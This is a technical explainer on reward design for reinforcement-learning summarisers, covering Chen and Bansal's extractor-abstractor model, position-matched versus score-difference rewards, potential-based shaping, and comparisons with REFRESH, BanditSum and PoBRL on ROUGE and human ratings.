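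The method assumes that every sentence of the reference summary is a rewritten version of some sentence in the article. The extractor then only has to find the right article sentences, in the right order, for the abstractor to rewrite. The assumption is only roughly true, since a summary sentence can combine facts from several places in the article, but it makes training much simpler.

### The extractor

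The extractor first turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers. It represents each word by 128 numbers, slides a set of learned filters over every run of three, four and five words, and keeps the strongest response of each filter. The resulting vector describes the sentence in isolation, but whether a sentence belongs in a summary also depends on the rest of the article. A recurrent network therefore processes the sentence vectors in both directions and produces a new vector $h_j$ for sentence *j* that takes the other sentences into account.

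A second recurrent network does the picking. At each step it takes in the vector of the sentence it picked last and compares its own state with every $h_j$. From this comparison it forms a weighted average of the sentence vectors, $e_t$, in which the sentences most relevant at this point count most. It then gives every sentence a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$u_j^t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_j + W_2 e_t) \qquad \pi_\theta(j \mid s_t) = \frac{\exp(u_j^t)}{\sum_k \exp(u_k^t)}$$

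Here *v*, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned parameters. This design, called a pointer network, selects from its own input items instead of a fixed list of options, so it can handle articles with any number of sentences. Besides the sentences, the network can pick one extra trainable vector, which ends the summary. A later section explains how the extractor learns to use this stop action.

During reinforcement learning, the program sets the score of every sentence already picked to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. The extractor therefore cannot pick the same sentence twice, but it can pick two sentences with the same content. In a sample summary from Chen and Bansal, the first sentence is about a lifeboat crew rescuing Oxford University's women rowers from the Thames, and the fourth is about the lifeboat institution coming to the team's assistance.

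The extractor can also pick sentences in any order. *Reinforcing Semantic-Symmetry for Document Summarization* (Song and Jing, 2021) includes the model's summary of an article about an airline passenger whom a stranger tried to choke. The article opens with the attack, but the summary puts that sentence last, two sentences after "the man was not restrained for the rest of the trip". A reader who reaches that quoted sentence doesn't yet know who the man is or what he did.

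### The abstractor

The abstractor reads one article sentence and writes one summary sentence. For each word, it either generates one from a vocabulary of 30,000 or copies one from the input. Copying lets it reproduce unusual names. The abstractor shares no parameters with the extractor.

Because each rewrite is independent of the others, the program can run them in parallel. Chen and Bansal's model summarised the whole test set in 0.68 hours, against 12.9 hours for See and colleagues' model. However, the abstractor has no information about the other sentences in the summary, so it may repeat their content. An optional reranker reduces this repetition by keeping five versions of each rewritten sentence, trying every combination (625 for a four-sentence summary), and choosing the one with the fewest repeated word pairs.

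The rewriting is mostly cutting. In the reranked summaries, 31.6% of four-word sequences do not occur in the article, compared with 9.7% for See and colleagues' model and 78.2% for the human references. But only 0.3% of single words are new, compared with 10.8% in the references. Most of the new four-word sequences probably come from deleting words in the middle of a sentence, which changes the sequences without adding new words.

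### Pretraining the two networks separately

Chen and Bansal train the extractor and the abstractor separately with cross-entropy before any reinforcement learning, because training them together from random parameters does not work. A random extractor mostly picks irrelevant sentences, and the abstractor cannot learn to write the reference from them. If the abstractor is random, it turns even a well-chosen sentence into a bad one, so the extractor's reward barely reflects the quality of its choice.

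The extractor needs labels for this, and the dataset has none. For each reference sentence $s_t$, Chen and Bansal take as the correct pick the article sentence $d_i$ with the highest ROUGE-L recall:

$$j_t = \arg\max_i \ \text{ROUGE-L}_{\text{recall}}(d_i, s_t)$$

The article about the rowers shows why Chen and Bansal use recall. One reference sentence is "the sunken eight was recovered and returned to oxford's base" (an eight is a rowing boat). An eighteen-word sentence in the article contains all ten of these words in the same order, but begins with the rowers' safe return to Putney. Its recall is 1.0 and its F1 only 0.71. The extra words do little harm at this stage because the abstractor should remove them, and Chen and Bansal want the picked sentence to contain as much usable information as possible. However, extra words never lower recall, so this rule favours long sentences.

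Each reference sentence gets exactly one label, whereas the joint search that Narayan and colleagues examined looks for the set of sentences that scores best as a whole. The labels also follow the order of the reference, so cross-entropy training already teaches the extractor to pick sentences in the order a journalist would mention them. The released code removes each article sentence from the candidates once it has matched, so no sentence serves as a label twice. The formula above omits this step.

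The same matches supply the abstractor's training data, with the matched article sentence as the input and the reference sentence as the target. These pairs are much shorter than a full article and its summary, so the abstractor trains quickly.

### The reward rule

Once both networks work tolerably well, reinforcement learning takes over the extractor's training. Write $g(d)$ for the abstractor's version of sentence *d*, and let the reference have *n* sentences. The reward for the action at step *t* is

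$$r_t = \begin{cases} \text{ROUGE-L}_{F_1}\big(g(d_{j_t}),\, s_t\big) & \text{for extracting a sentence, if } t \le n \\ 0 & \text{for extracting a sentence, if } t > n \\ \text{ROUGE-1}_{F_1}\big(\text{whole summary},\, \text{whole reference}\big) & \text{for stopping} \end{cases}$$

Each rewritten sentence is compared only with the reference sentence in the same position, so a good sentence in the wrong position can get a low score, as the next section explains.

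The rewards use F1, where the labels used recall, because the score now applies to the rewritten sentence, which should be as concise as the reference. Chen and Bansal use two kinds of ROUGE because they regard ROUGE-L as the better measure of fluency within a sentence, and ROUGE-1 as the better check that the finished summary contains all the important information.

Neither score uses the article. Song and Jing object that a system trained this way can produce readable sentences that are unimportant or even irrelevant to the article. They multiply the extractor's sentence reward by a learned measure of semantic consistency.

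### One update

The training program repeats the following loop with batches of 32 articles:

```
for each article in the batch:
    sample picks from the extractor until it samples "stop"
    rewrite every picked sentence with the frozen abstractor
    for each pick t:
        r[t] = ROUGE-L F1(rewritten[t], reference[t])
               or 0 if the reference has no sentence t
    r[stop] = ROUGE-1 F1(whole summary, whole reference)

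    G = 0
    for each step t, from "stop" back to the first pick:
        G = r[t] + 0.95 * G
        G[t] = G

standardise all G[t] in the batch to mean 0, standard deviation 1

for every step of every article:
    advantage = G[t] - critic(state[t])

actor loss  = - average of advantage * log P(action)
critic loss = average of (critic(state[t]) - G[t])^2
update the extractor and the critic
```

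The paper uses a discount factor of 0.95, but the training function in the released code defaults to 0.99, so anyone who calls the function directly has to set it to 0.95 to match the paper. The difference is modest in episodes this short. With four picks before the stop action, the first pick's return includes 81% of the final ROUGE-1 reward at 0.95 and 96% at 0.99.

In the supplement's formula for the return, *t* is both the current step and the index of the sum, so read literally, the formula gives every step the same return. Song and Jing restate it as a sum from the current step onwards, which matches the code.

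Suppose the reference has three sentences, and the extractor picks four before it stops. The rewards and the critic's predictions in the table below are invented. To standardise the returns, we assume that those in the whole batch have a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Step | Reward | Return | Standardised return | Critic's prediction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick 1 | 0.60 | 1.71 | 1.22 | 1.00 | +0.22 |
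| Pick 2 | 0.30 | 1.17 | 0.14 | 0.30 | −0.16 |
| Pick 3 | 0.50 | 0.92 | −0.37 | −0.50 | +0.13 |
| Pick 4 | 0 | 0.44 | −1.33 | −1.10 | −0.23 |
| Stop | 0.46 | 0.46 | −1.28 | −1.40 | +0.12 |

This update makes picks 1 and 3 and the stop action more likely, and picks 2 and 4 less likely. The standardised returns alone would have made pick 3 and the stop action less likely, even though both went better than usual. These returns fall from step to step, mainly because less reward remains to be collected. The critic's low predictions for those two steps correct for this fall.

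Chen and Bansal report in their paper's *Supplementary* notes that standardising the returns helps training converge. They compute the mean and standard deviation across all the articles in the batch, whereas GRPO computes them separately for each input. Using batch-wide statistics therefore gives no extra weight to an article whose sampled summaries all score about the same.

The critic has the same structure as the network that picks sentences, except that its last layer outputs a single number. It serves only as a baseline, so by the proof in the previous section its errors do not change the average update. According to the paper, the critic shares the extractor's sentence encoder, and the critic's error helps train that encoder. Ranzato and colleagues blocked this training signal in MIXER because they feared a feedback loop.

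The released code has a further quirk. It uses the critic's live output when it computes the advantage, without shielding the critic from the actor's loss, so minimising that loss also changes the critic. For a single step the actor's loss is $-(G_t - b)\log \pi$, where *b* is the critic's prediction. Its slope with respect to *b* is log π, which is negative, so gradient descent pushes *b* up. The critic's own loss pulls it back towards the return, and the two forces balance when

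$$b = \mathbb{E}[G_t] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[-\log \pi]$$

The critic's target is therefore too high, and the excess is largest where the extractor spreads its probability over many sentences. If four sentences are equally likely, the excess is 0.69 standard deviations. Because the excess depends only on the state, the proof still applies to the baseline, but the critic probably reduces noise less than it otherwise would.

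Reinforcement learning takes most of the training time. On one K40 graphics processor, it ran for 15.56 hours, after 4.15 hours of pretraining the abstractor. Pretraining the extractor took about an hour and a half and could run at the same time as the abstractor's pretraining.

### Why the abstractor stays frozen

The abstractor's parameters stay fixed during reinforcement learning. Continuing its cross-entropy training would require a correct target for every sentence it rewrites, but the extractor sometimes samples sentences that match nothing in the reference and so have no target. Chen and Bansal tried training the abstractor on ROUGE instead in preliminary experiments, but overall ROUGE did not improve. They suspect that rewarding each sentence separately made the abstractor repeat information across sentences.

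Freezing the abstractor was also meant to protect the fluency of the summaries, which word-level training on ROUGE might damage. The extractor can then raise the score only by choosing different source sentences, and the wording of the summary still comes from a network trained to imitate human writing. This prevents one form of reward hacking, though the extractor can still favour sentences that merely share words with the reference.

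Freezing the abstractor also preserves its mistakes. In the article about the rowers, the crew returned to Putney and the sunken boat went back to Oxford's base. The abstractor dropped the middle of the sentence, producing the false statement "the rowers were returned to oxford 's base". The extractor had picked the right sentence, but the error lowers the overlap with the reference, and the update can only change how likely the extractor is to pick that sentence again. In effect, the extractor learns to choose sentences that this particular abstractor rewrites well.

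The reranker fixed this error by luck, since it only counts repeated word pairs and cannot check facts. It kept the same four picks but chose another version of the third, "the sunken eight was recovered and returned to oxford 's base", and the summary's ROUGE-1 score rose from 48.54 to 60.42.

### Scores with and without reinforcement learning

These results date from 2018 and are of historical interest, since most summarisers are now large pretrained language models that developers prompt or fine-tune. Developers kept using ROUGE rewards for a time after moving to newer architectures. For example, the *Quick Start* guide for RL4LMs, a library for training language models by reinforcement learning, includes a command for training the pretrained model T5-base on CNN/Daily Mail with PPO and a ROUGE-1 reward.

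Chen and Bansal tested the extractor alone and with the abstractor. When the extractor works alone, the reward applies to the original sentences. They also built a simpler model, listed in the table as the "simple extractor", which scores each sentence without regard to earlier picks and takes the highest-scoring ones in article order. METEOR, in the last column, also matches word stems and synonyms, and weights recall more heavily than precision.

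| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 | 22.21 |
| Simple extractor, no RL | 40.63 | 18.35 | 36.82 | 22.91 |
| Pointer extractor, no RL | 40.17 | 18.11 | 36.41 | 22.81 |
| Pointer extractor, RL | 41.47 | 18.72 | 37.76 | 22.35 |
| Simple extractor and abstractor, no RL | 39.30 | 17.02 | 36.93 | 20.05 |
| Pointer extractor and abstractor, no RL | 38.38 | 16.12 | 36.04 | 19.39 |
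| Pointer extractor and abstractor, RL | 40.04 | 17.61 | 37.59 | 21.00 |
| The same with reranking | 40.88 | 17.80 | 38.54 | 20.38 |

Reinforcement learning raised the pointer extractor's ROUGE-1 score from 40.17 to 41.47 but lowered its METEOR score from 22.81 to 22.35. With the abstractor, both scores rose, ROUGE-1 from 38.38 to 40.04 and METEOR from 19.39 to 21.00. Chen and Bansal describe the gains as statistically significant on all metrics, with and without the abstractor, but this cannot be right for the extractor's METEOR score.

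Summary length may explain the fall, but this is a guess because the paper does not report lengths. The rewards use F1, which penalises surplus text, while METEOR emphasises recall and so penalises long summaries less. The reranker, which makes summaries more compact, also raised ROUGE and lowered METEOR. On the version of the dataset with codes in place of names, the extractive ROUGE-2 score also fell slightly, from 16.65 to 16.58. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, the two metrics that formed the reward, rose in every comparison.

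The gain also depends on the baseline. Before reinforcement learning, the pointer extractor was worse than the simple one, perhaps because it has to learn a sentence order, which ROUGE largely ignores. After reinforcement learning, it was better than the simple one by only 0.84 ROUGE-1 points without the abstractor and 0.74 with it.

Better judgement about which sentences matter may not explain all of the gain. Without reinforcement learning, the systems extract a fixed number of sentences, which Chen and Bansal tuned on the validation set. The extractor trained with reinforcement learning decides the number for each article, and it learned under the ban on repeated picks. It also learned from its own earlier picks instead of the correct ones, which reduces exposure bias. Some of these changes would help even if ROUGE were a poor guide to importance. A constant-reward run like Choshen and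 colleagues' could have isolated part of their effect, but the paper does not include one.

Choosing the sentences does seem to matter, though. Applying the same abstractor to the first three sentences of each article gives a ROUGE-1 score of 37.37, 2.67 points below the trained system. The system with reinforcement learning also outscored See and colleagues' model on 567 news articles from the 2002 Document Understanding Conference, with a ROUGE-1 score of 39.46 against 37.22. Neither model had trained on those articles.

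### The human comparison

Chen and Bansal also asked people to compare summaries of 100 articles drawn at random from the test set. They recruited three raters per article through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The raters saw the article, the reference and two unlabelled summaries, one from the reranked model and one from See and colleagues' model. They picked the better summary, or declared a tie, on readability and on relevance, which included correctness and the absence of repetition.

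| | Relevance | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Bansal's model preferred | 137 | 133 |
| See and colleagues' model preferred | 120 | 128 |
| Tie | 43 | 39 |

Chen and Bansal conclude that their model is better on both relevance and readability, but the margins are small. If the raters had no real preference, and ties are left out, a relevance gap of at least 17 votes would occur by chance about 30% of the time, and a readability gap of at least five votes about 75% of the time. These figures treat the 300 judgements as independent, which probably understates the role of chance, because three people judged each pair of summaries.

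The comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because the two systems also differ in architecture, pretraining and reranking. See and colleagues' model was never trained on ROUGE. The readability result fits the claim that freezing the abstractor protects fluency, but no rater saw summaries from an abstractor trained on ROUGE. Measuring how the reward affected human ratings would have required showing raters summaries from the same extractor and abstractor before and after reinforcement learning.

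## How much credit each extracted sentence gets

Chen and Bansal's extractor receives a reward after each sentence it picks, which should separate good picks from bad ones better than a single final score would. But each reward depends on the pick's position as well as its content, and a pick can earn a reward while lowering the score of the whole summary. A constructed example shows both problems.

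### The same sentences in two orders

Suppose the reference has two sentences, A and B, of ten words each. The extractor can pick two article sentences whose rewritten versions, a and b, also have ten words each. Their ROUGE-L F1 scores against the reference sentences are:

| | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Together, a and b match 11 of the reference's 20 words, so the finished summary has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.55 in either order. With Chen and Bansal's reward rule and a discount factor of 0.95, the two orders nevertheless earn very different returns:

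| Order | First pick | Second pick | Stop | Return of the first pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 + 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.95 × 0.55) = 1.57 |
| b, a | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 + 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.95 × 0.55) = 0.69 |

The whole difference comes from matching by position, since the released training code, *rl.py*, does not search for a better match. The reward therefore penalises differences in sentence order, which do not affect ROUGE-1 or the ROUGE-L score for whole summaries in the final evaluation.

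One extra sentence can also change which reference sentence each later pick is scored against. If the extractor opens with a background sentence that the journalist left out, the program scores the next pick against B. Sentence b would then get 0.5 and a only 0.1, although a would add more of the reference's words. A third pick would get nothing, because the reference has no third sentence.

Some sensitivity to order may be useful. The summary of the airline attack in the previous section was confusing because the attack came last, and the ROUGE score could not reflect that. Position matching pushes the extractor towards the journalist's order, but it penalises a harmless swap as heavily as a confusing one.

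### Paying for a sentence that lowers the score

Now suppose the extractor has already picked a, and the article has no sentence like b. The only other candidate is c, a weak sentence that still has 20 words after rewriting. Three of them match words in B, in the right order, so its ROUGE-L recall is 3/10, its precision is 3/20 and its F1 score is 0.2.

On its own, a matches six words of the reference, which gives a ROUGE-1 precision of 6/10, a recall of 6/20 and an F1 score of 0.40. Adding c raises the number of matches to nine but the length to 30 words, so precision falls to 9/30, recall rises to 9/20, and F1 falls to 0.36. The summary is now worse by the metric that the extractor is supposed to maximise. The returns favour c all the same:

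- Stopping after a earns 0.40.
- Picking c and then stopping earns 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.36 = 0.54.

The rule in effect counts c's matches twice, once in the sentence reward and again in the final score. Picking c lowers the final score by only 0.04, far less than c's own reward of 0.2. If only two of c's 20 words matched, picking it would still earn 0.44, although ROUGE-1 would drop to 0.32. Picking c would leave ROUGE-1 unchanged only if four of its words matched.

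This effect has limits. If b were available, picking it after a would earn 1.02, so a good sentence still gets a higher reward than a weak one. The extractor also stops earning sentence rewards once it has made as many picks as the reference has sentences. It learns to add filler when the article has no more good sentences but the reference still has unmatched ones.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

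Reinforcement learning researchers have long known that extra rewards can backfire. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), cite a 1998 experiment in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The program was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away from it, so it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the half of each lap that led towards the goal.

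Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and add to each move from *s* to *s′* the reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based reward shaping. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back incurs a penalty that cancels it, so riding in circles no longer increases the total reward.

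Adding up the extra rewards over an episode of *N* actions shows why the best policy stays the same. Each potential appears twice with opposite signs, except for the first and the last:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\, \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential Φ(*s*₀) is the same whatever the policy does, but the final potential depends on where the policy's actions end the episode. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example where this leads to the wrong choice. One final state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the second state is the better choice for any discount factor above about 0.1. Setting the potential of every final state to zero solves the problem. The extra rewards then shift every episode's return by the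 same amount, −Φ(*s*₀), so they cannot change which policy is best.

If Chen and Bansal's sentence rewards were potential-based additions to the final ROUGE-1 reward, their discounted sum would be the same for every possible summary of an article. In the constructed example, the sum is 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1.08 for a followed by b, 0.20 for b followed by a, and 0.6 for a alone. The rewards are therefore not potential-based, and an extractor that maximises its return does not necessarily maximise ROUGE-1.

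Failing the test does not by itself prove that the rewards do harm, because Ng and colleagues show only that extra rewards of any other form may lead to a worse policy without further assumptions about the task. Here, sentence c is the counterexample, because the extractor does better by adding it than by stopping.

### Paying for the change in score

A natural potential for an unfinished summary is its own ROUGE score. Write $R_t$ for the score of the summary after *t* picks, with $R_0 = 0$. If the only original reward is the final score, and there is no discounting, shaping with this potential gives

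$$r_t = R_t - R_{t-1}$$

for each pick. The stop action then earns nothing, because the final score and the potential that has to be given back cancel out. All the rewards add up to the final score.

*Summary Level Training of Sentence Rewriting for Abstractive Summarization* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2019) rewards the extractor for each sentence by the change in score *R* when that sentence is added. It takes this idea from Bahdanau and colleagues, who applied it to single words, and uses it for whole sentences in Chen and Bansal's framework. *R* is the ROUGE-L F1 score of the whole summary so far against the whole reference, so it doesn't matter which reference sentence an extracted sentence resembles.

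The table below shows the return under three reward rules in the constructed example, from the second step onwards, after the extractor has picked a. *R* is ROUGE-1 throughout to keep the numbers comparable.

| Reward rule | Stop | Pick b, then stop | Pick c, then stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-matched, discount factor 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.02 | 0.54 |
| Final score only, no discounting | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
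| Change in score, no discounting | 0 | 0.15 | −0.04 |

Rewarding each pick by the change in score gives c a reward of −0.04, which is the amount by which it lowers the score. This also penalises repetition. If the second pick were a ten-word sentence that repeated a's six matching words, the score would fall from 0.40 to 0.30, and its reward would be −0.10.

The last two rows differ by 0.40 in every column, and this is no coincidence. Without discounting, the return from step *t* of a summary with *k* picks is

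$$G_t = (R_t - R_{t-1}) + \dots + (R_k - R_{k-1}) = R_k - R_{t-1}$$

When each pick is rewarded with the change in score it causes, the rewards from that pick onward add up to the final score minus the score before the pick. The score before the pick depends only on the state, so it is a valid baseline by the earlier proof. On average, rewarding changes therefore produces the same update as rewarding only the final score. It can reduce the noise, though, because a pick no longer gets credit for the score that came before it. *Reward Shaping* (2023), a set of course notes, makes the related point that shaping of this kind leaves the advantage of every action unchanged. The two schemes would therefore be equivalent with a perfect critic, but a real critic has to learn its predictions, and it has less to learn when the program subtracts the known part of the score.

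Bae and colleagues state that their shaped reward does not change the best policy, but their training departs from the theory in two ways. They use a discount factor of 0.95, and they add a reward for stopping, equal to 0.08 times the final score, to make the stop action easier to learn. With discounting, a potential-based reward would be $\gamma R_t - R_{t-1}$, which the plain difference in scores only approximates. The distortion is small. In the example, the first pick's return is 0.58 in either order, and after a, stopping earns 0.03 while adding c earns −0.01.

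### What the change achieved

To estimate how much there was to gain, Bae and colleagues first rewrote every sentence in the test articles with their abstractor and looked for the best possible summaries. Matching each reference sentence with its most similar rewritten sentence, which corresponds to Chen and Bansal's best reward, gave a ROUGE-1 score of 52.09. Trying all combinations of up to five sentences gave 55.51. A summariser that learned the position-matched reward perfectly would score about 3.4 points below the best combinations.

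A greedy search, which at each step adds the sentence that raises the score most, reached 55.27. This is encouraging for rewards based on changes in score, because it means the sentence with the largest immediate gain rarely spoils the rest of the summary.

The comparison that matters most is between two versions of the same model, one trained with each reward:

| Training reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
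|---|---|---|---|
| Position-matched | 40.82 | 18.63 | 38.41 |
| Change in summary score | 40.85 | 18.77 | 38.44 |
| Position-matched, with reranking | 41.58 | 18.72 | 39.31 |
| Change in summary score, with reranking | 41.90 | 19.08 | 39.64 |

Bae and colleagues conclude that their reward is consistently better, but the gain is about a third of a point with reranking and only 0.03 without it. Their main results table also lists a ROUGE-1 score of 41.00 for what seems to be the same model as the one with 40.85 here. That difference of 0.15 is larger than the gain without reranking, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs.

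One likely reason the flawed reward did so little damage is that both models score more than ten points below either ceiling, so they make many mistakes that have nothing to do with the reward rule. Pretraining may also help. In Chen and Bansal's system, the pretraining labels follow the order of the reference, which makes bad mismatches rarer. Bae and colleagues pretrain on sentences chosen by greedy search, so their extractor has learned something about which sentences work well together before reinforcement learning begins.

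Adding reinforcement learning made a bigger difference than the choice between the two rewards. It raised the ROUGE-1 score of the extractor and abstractor together from 40.14 to 41.00, and the score of the extractor alone from 42.29 to 42.76. On *New York Times* articles, ROUGE-1 recall at a limited length rose from 44.41 to 46.63.

For each of 20 articles, Bae and colleagues also asked three people to rank summaries from three systems, with two points for first place and one for second. Their model received 66 points for relevance, against 58 for the extractive system BERTSUM and 56 for Chen and Bansal's system. For readability, the totals were 61, 60 and 59 respectively. If people had ranked the summaries at random, each total would typically have been within about six points of 60, so these results are weak evidence of any difference. The results also can't isolate the effect of the reward,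 because Bae and colleagues had replaced Chen and Bansal's sentence encoder with BERT, a large pretrained language model.

### One reward for the whole summary

The alternative is to reward only the finished summary. Mollá (2017), in *Towards the Use of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Global Policy*, did this for a system that answers biomedical questions by extracting sentences from supplied texts. The system goes through the first 30 sentences in order and keeps or skips each one. The reward is zero until the end, when it is the summary's ROUGE-L score, without discounting.

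The training program averages the gradients of all the decisions and multiplies the result by that single score, without a baseline, so good and bad decisions get the same credit. With a small network and data from 1,799 questions, the system still improved its ROUGE-L score on both training and test questions until it began to overfit after about 200,000 training steps. Mollá presents this as a proof of concept and does not compare it with stepwise rewards, so it shows only that a terminal reward can be enough to learn from.

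Narayan and colleagues also give one reward per summary, the average of the ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L F1 scores, but they restrict which summaries the model can sample. For each article, their system, REFRESH, takes the ten sentences that score highest individually. It then scores every combination of up to three of these sentences for CNN articles, or up to four for *Daily Mail* articles (at most 385 combinations). During training, the model samples only from the five best combinations for each CNN article and the 15 best for each *Daily Mail* article.

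A sentence gets credit for appearing often in good summaries. In the article about the Chikungunya virus, the sentence saying that the virus is painful but not deadly appears in nearly all of the best combinations. Another sentence has the second-highest individual score of those listed but appears in none of the top five combinations, so rewarding sentences individually would have given it too much credit.

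The restriction makes training faster and less noisy, but the model never samples poor summaries, so it can't learn from their low scores. This brings the method close to supervised training on several good answers at once. Its gradient also only approximates the true policy gradient. Bae and colleagues point out that REFRESH may also include two sentences with the same content in one summary. Each sentence may appear in many good summaries, though never together, so both rank high, and REFRESH builds its summaries from the top-ranked sentences.

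REFRESH scored 40.0 on ROUGE-1, against 39.6 for the opening sentences of the article. The difference was much larger in a human evaluation with 20 articles, where readers who saw only the summary answered 66% of questions about the story correctly with REFRESH and 36% with the opening sentences. Narayan and colleagues wrote the questions from the reference summaries, so the questions tested for the same content that ROUGE rewards. The evaluation did not include the same model trained without reinforcement learning, so it cannot show how much the reward contributed.

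Dong, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *BanditSum*, go a step further and treat the entire summary as a single action. This makes the task a contextual bandit, a reinforcement learning problem in which every episode has just one step. The network reads the whole article and gives each sentence *i* an affinity $\pi_i$ between 0 and 1. The program then draws three different sentences, with probabilities proportional to the affinities of those still left. The probability of drawing the sentences $i_1, i_2, i_3$ from an article of *N* sentences is

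$$p(i_1, i_2, i_3) = \prod_{j=1}^{3} \left( \frac{\epsilon}{N - j + 1} + \frac{(1-\epsilon)\, \pi_{i_j}}{\sum_k \pi_k - \sum_{k<j} \pi_{i_k}} \right)$$

where the small number ε gives every sentence some chance. Leaving ε aside, if four sentences have affinities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the first has a probability of 0.8/2.0 = 0.4 of being drawn first. If it is, the second has a probability of 0.6/1.2 = 0.5 of being next.

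Limiting the summary to three sentences leaves far fewer extracts to search. A 30-sentence article has about a billion possible extracts of any length, but only 24,360 ordered selections of three sentences. This search space is small enough for BanditSum to learn from randomly initialised parameters, without the supervised pretraining that Chen and Bansal needed.

The training program samples 20 summaries per article and compares each one's score with that of the model's greedy summary. The score is for the whole summary, so its three sentences get the same credit, but over many samples, sentences that tend to appear in higher-scoring summaries get more credit on average. In the constructed example, suppose that summaries have two sentences and that the three words c shares with the reference are also in b. The scores are then 0.55 for a and b, 0.36 for a and c, and 0.20 for b and c. The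 average score is 0.46 for summaries containing a, 0.38 for those containing b and 0.28 for those containing c, compared with 0.37 overall. Sampling therefore raises a's affinity and lowers c's.

The baseline is essential here, as Dong and colleagues' model scored about two ROUGE points lower without one. The choice of baseline made little difference. Models using the greedy score, the batch average or the long-run average all performed about the same after one epoch.

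BanditSum's policy does not make its decisions in sequence, which Dong and colleagues consider an important advantage. They compared it with RNES, an extractor trained by reinforcement learning that decides on each sentence in turn, from the top of the article to the bottom. From a sample of 1,000 articles, they took the 50 whose best sentences came earliest and the 50 whose best sentences came latest. They trained the models from scratch on each set and scored them on the same articles. BanditSum found better summaries faster on both sets, and its lead was especially clear when the best sentences came late. Limiting RNES to three sentences did not close the gap.

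This experiment tests how well each method searches but doesn't measure how well it handles new articles. Its results also don't apply directly to Chen and Bansal's extractor, which picks sentences one at a time but can choose any sentence at any step.

BanditSum does not treat extraction as an ordered sequence, so it cannot adjust to the sentences it has already picked. It fixes all the affinities in advance, so if two sentences say the same thing, the network has to give one of them a low affinity whether or not it draws the other. This seems to have worked in practice, since human judges found BanditSum's summaries less redundant than those of REFRESH (average rank 1.30 against 1.55, where 1 is best). They ranked its coverage worse (1.58 against 1.34) and its overall quality slightly better (1.50 against 1.53). Dong and colleagues take the overall result as a sign that the exact policy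 gradient is better than REFRESH's approximation, but with 20 judgements in total, the difference amounts to less than one vote.

### Separate policies for separate qualities

All of these schemes fold everything a summary should do into one reward. Redundancy is a bigger problem when the input is several articles about the same event, because many sentences report the same fact. Su, Su and colleagues (2021), in *PoBRL*, therefore train two extractors with actor-critic methods, one for importance and one for redundancy. At each step, they combine the two probabilities of picking a sentence:

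$$P = \lambda P_{\text{importance}} - (1 - \lambda) P_{\text{redundancy}}$$

The system can keep the weight λ fixed or set it at each step from the difference between the two policies' advantages. In the second case, the critics' estimates influence which sentences the system picks as well as how it learns.

The rewards are close to Chen and Bansal's, except that the redundancy policy's reward for each pick is ROUGE-L precision instead of F1. Su and colleagues say that this helps the policy recognise overlap with sentences it has already extracted. But the formula as written compares each pick with the reference, not with earlier picks, so it is unclear why precision should measure repetition.

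The combination did better than the importance policy alone. On Multi-News, a collection of news stories with several source articles each, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.01 to 46.51 with the adaptive weight, and to 45.13 with a fixed weight of 0.8. The effect on ROUGE-2 is uncertain, because the combination scored 17.33 and the paper gives the importance policy's score as 17.63 in a table but 15.65 in the text. The average ROUGE-L overlap between sentences of the same summary fell from 2.28 to 0.19.

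Human judges gave the combined system 4.68 out of 5 for avoiding redundancy, while the best of three other systems got 3.46. It was almost level with the best of them on grammar and coherence. The judges did not see the single policy's summaries, so the automatic overlap score is the only direct evidence that combining the policies reduced repetition.

### Which scheme to use

The published scores do not show that any one way of assigning credit is best. The table gives CNN/Daily Mail results for four extractors, used without rewriting the extracted sentences.

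| Extractor | Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayan and colleagues | One per summary, from preselected summaries | 40.0 | 18.2 | 36.6 |
| Dong and colleagues | One per summary, as a single action | 41.5 | 18.7 | 37.6 |
| Chen and Bansal | One per pick, matched by position | 41.5 | 18.7 | 37.8 |
| Bae and colleagues | One per pick, change in summary score | 42.8 | 19.9 | 39.1 |

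Chen and Bansal's extractor and BanditSum score almost the same, although they assign credit in opposite ways. Bae and colleagues' lead comes mostly from BERT, since their extractor already scored 42.3 on ROUGE-1 before reinforcement learning. The systems also differ in how they prepare the text and choose the number of sentences, and no study has trained the same extractor with each of the four rewards.

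The choice of reward has to rest mostly on theory, which supports rewarding each sentence by the change it makes to the ROUGE score if the extractor picks sentences one at a time and chooses its own summary length. This reward has the same optimum as the final score, and harmful or repeated sentences lose credit at the step where the extractor picks them. It requires one more ROUGE calculation per pick, which takes little compute compared with running the networks.

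A terminal reward has the same optimum as stepwise rewards and is simpler to program. It becomes more attractive as the critic improves or the number of samples per article grows, because both reduce the noise that stepwise rewards are meant to remove. Treating the summary as one action suits summaries of a fixed length, especially if there are no good labels for pretraining. BanditSum takes this approach, but its 20 samples per article made training slow. It took about 76 hours, whereas REFRESH took about 12, not counting the time to score its candidate summaries in advance.

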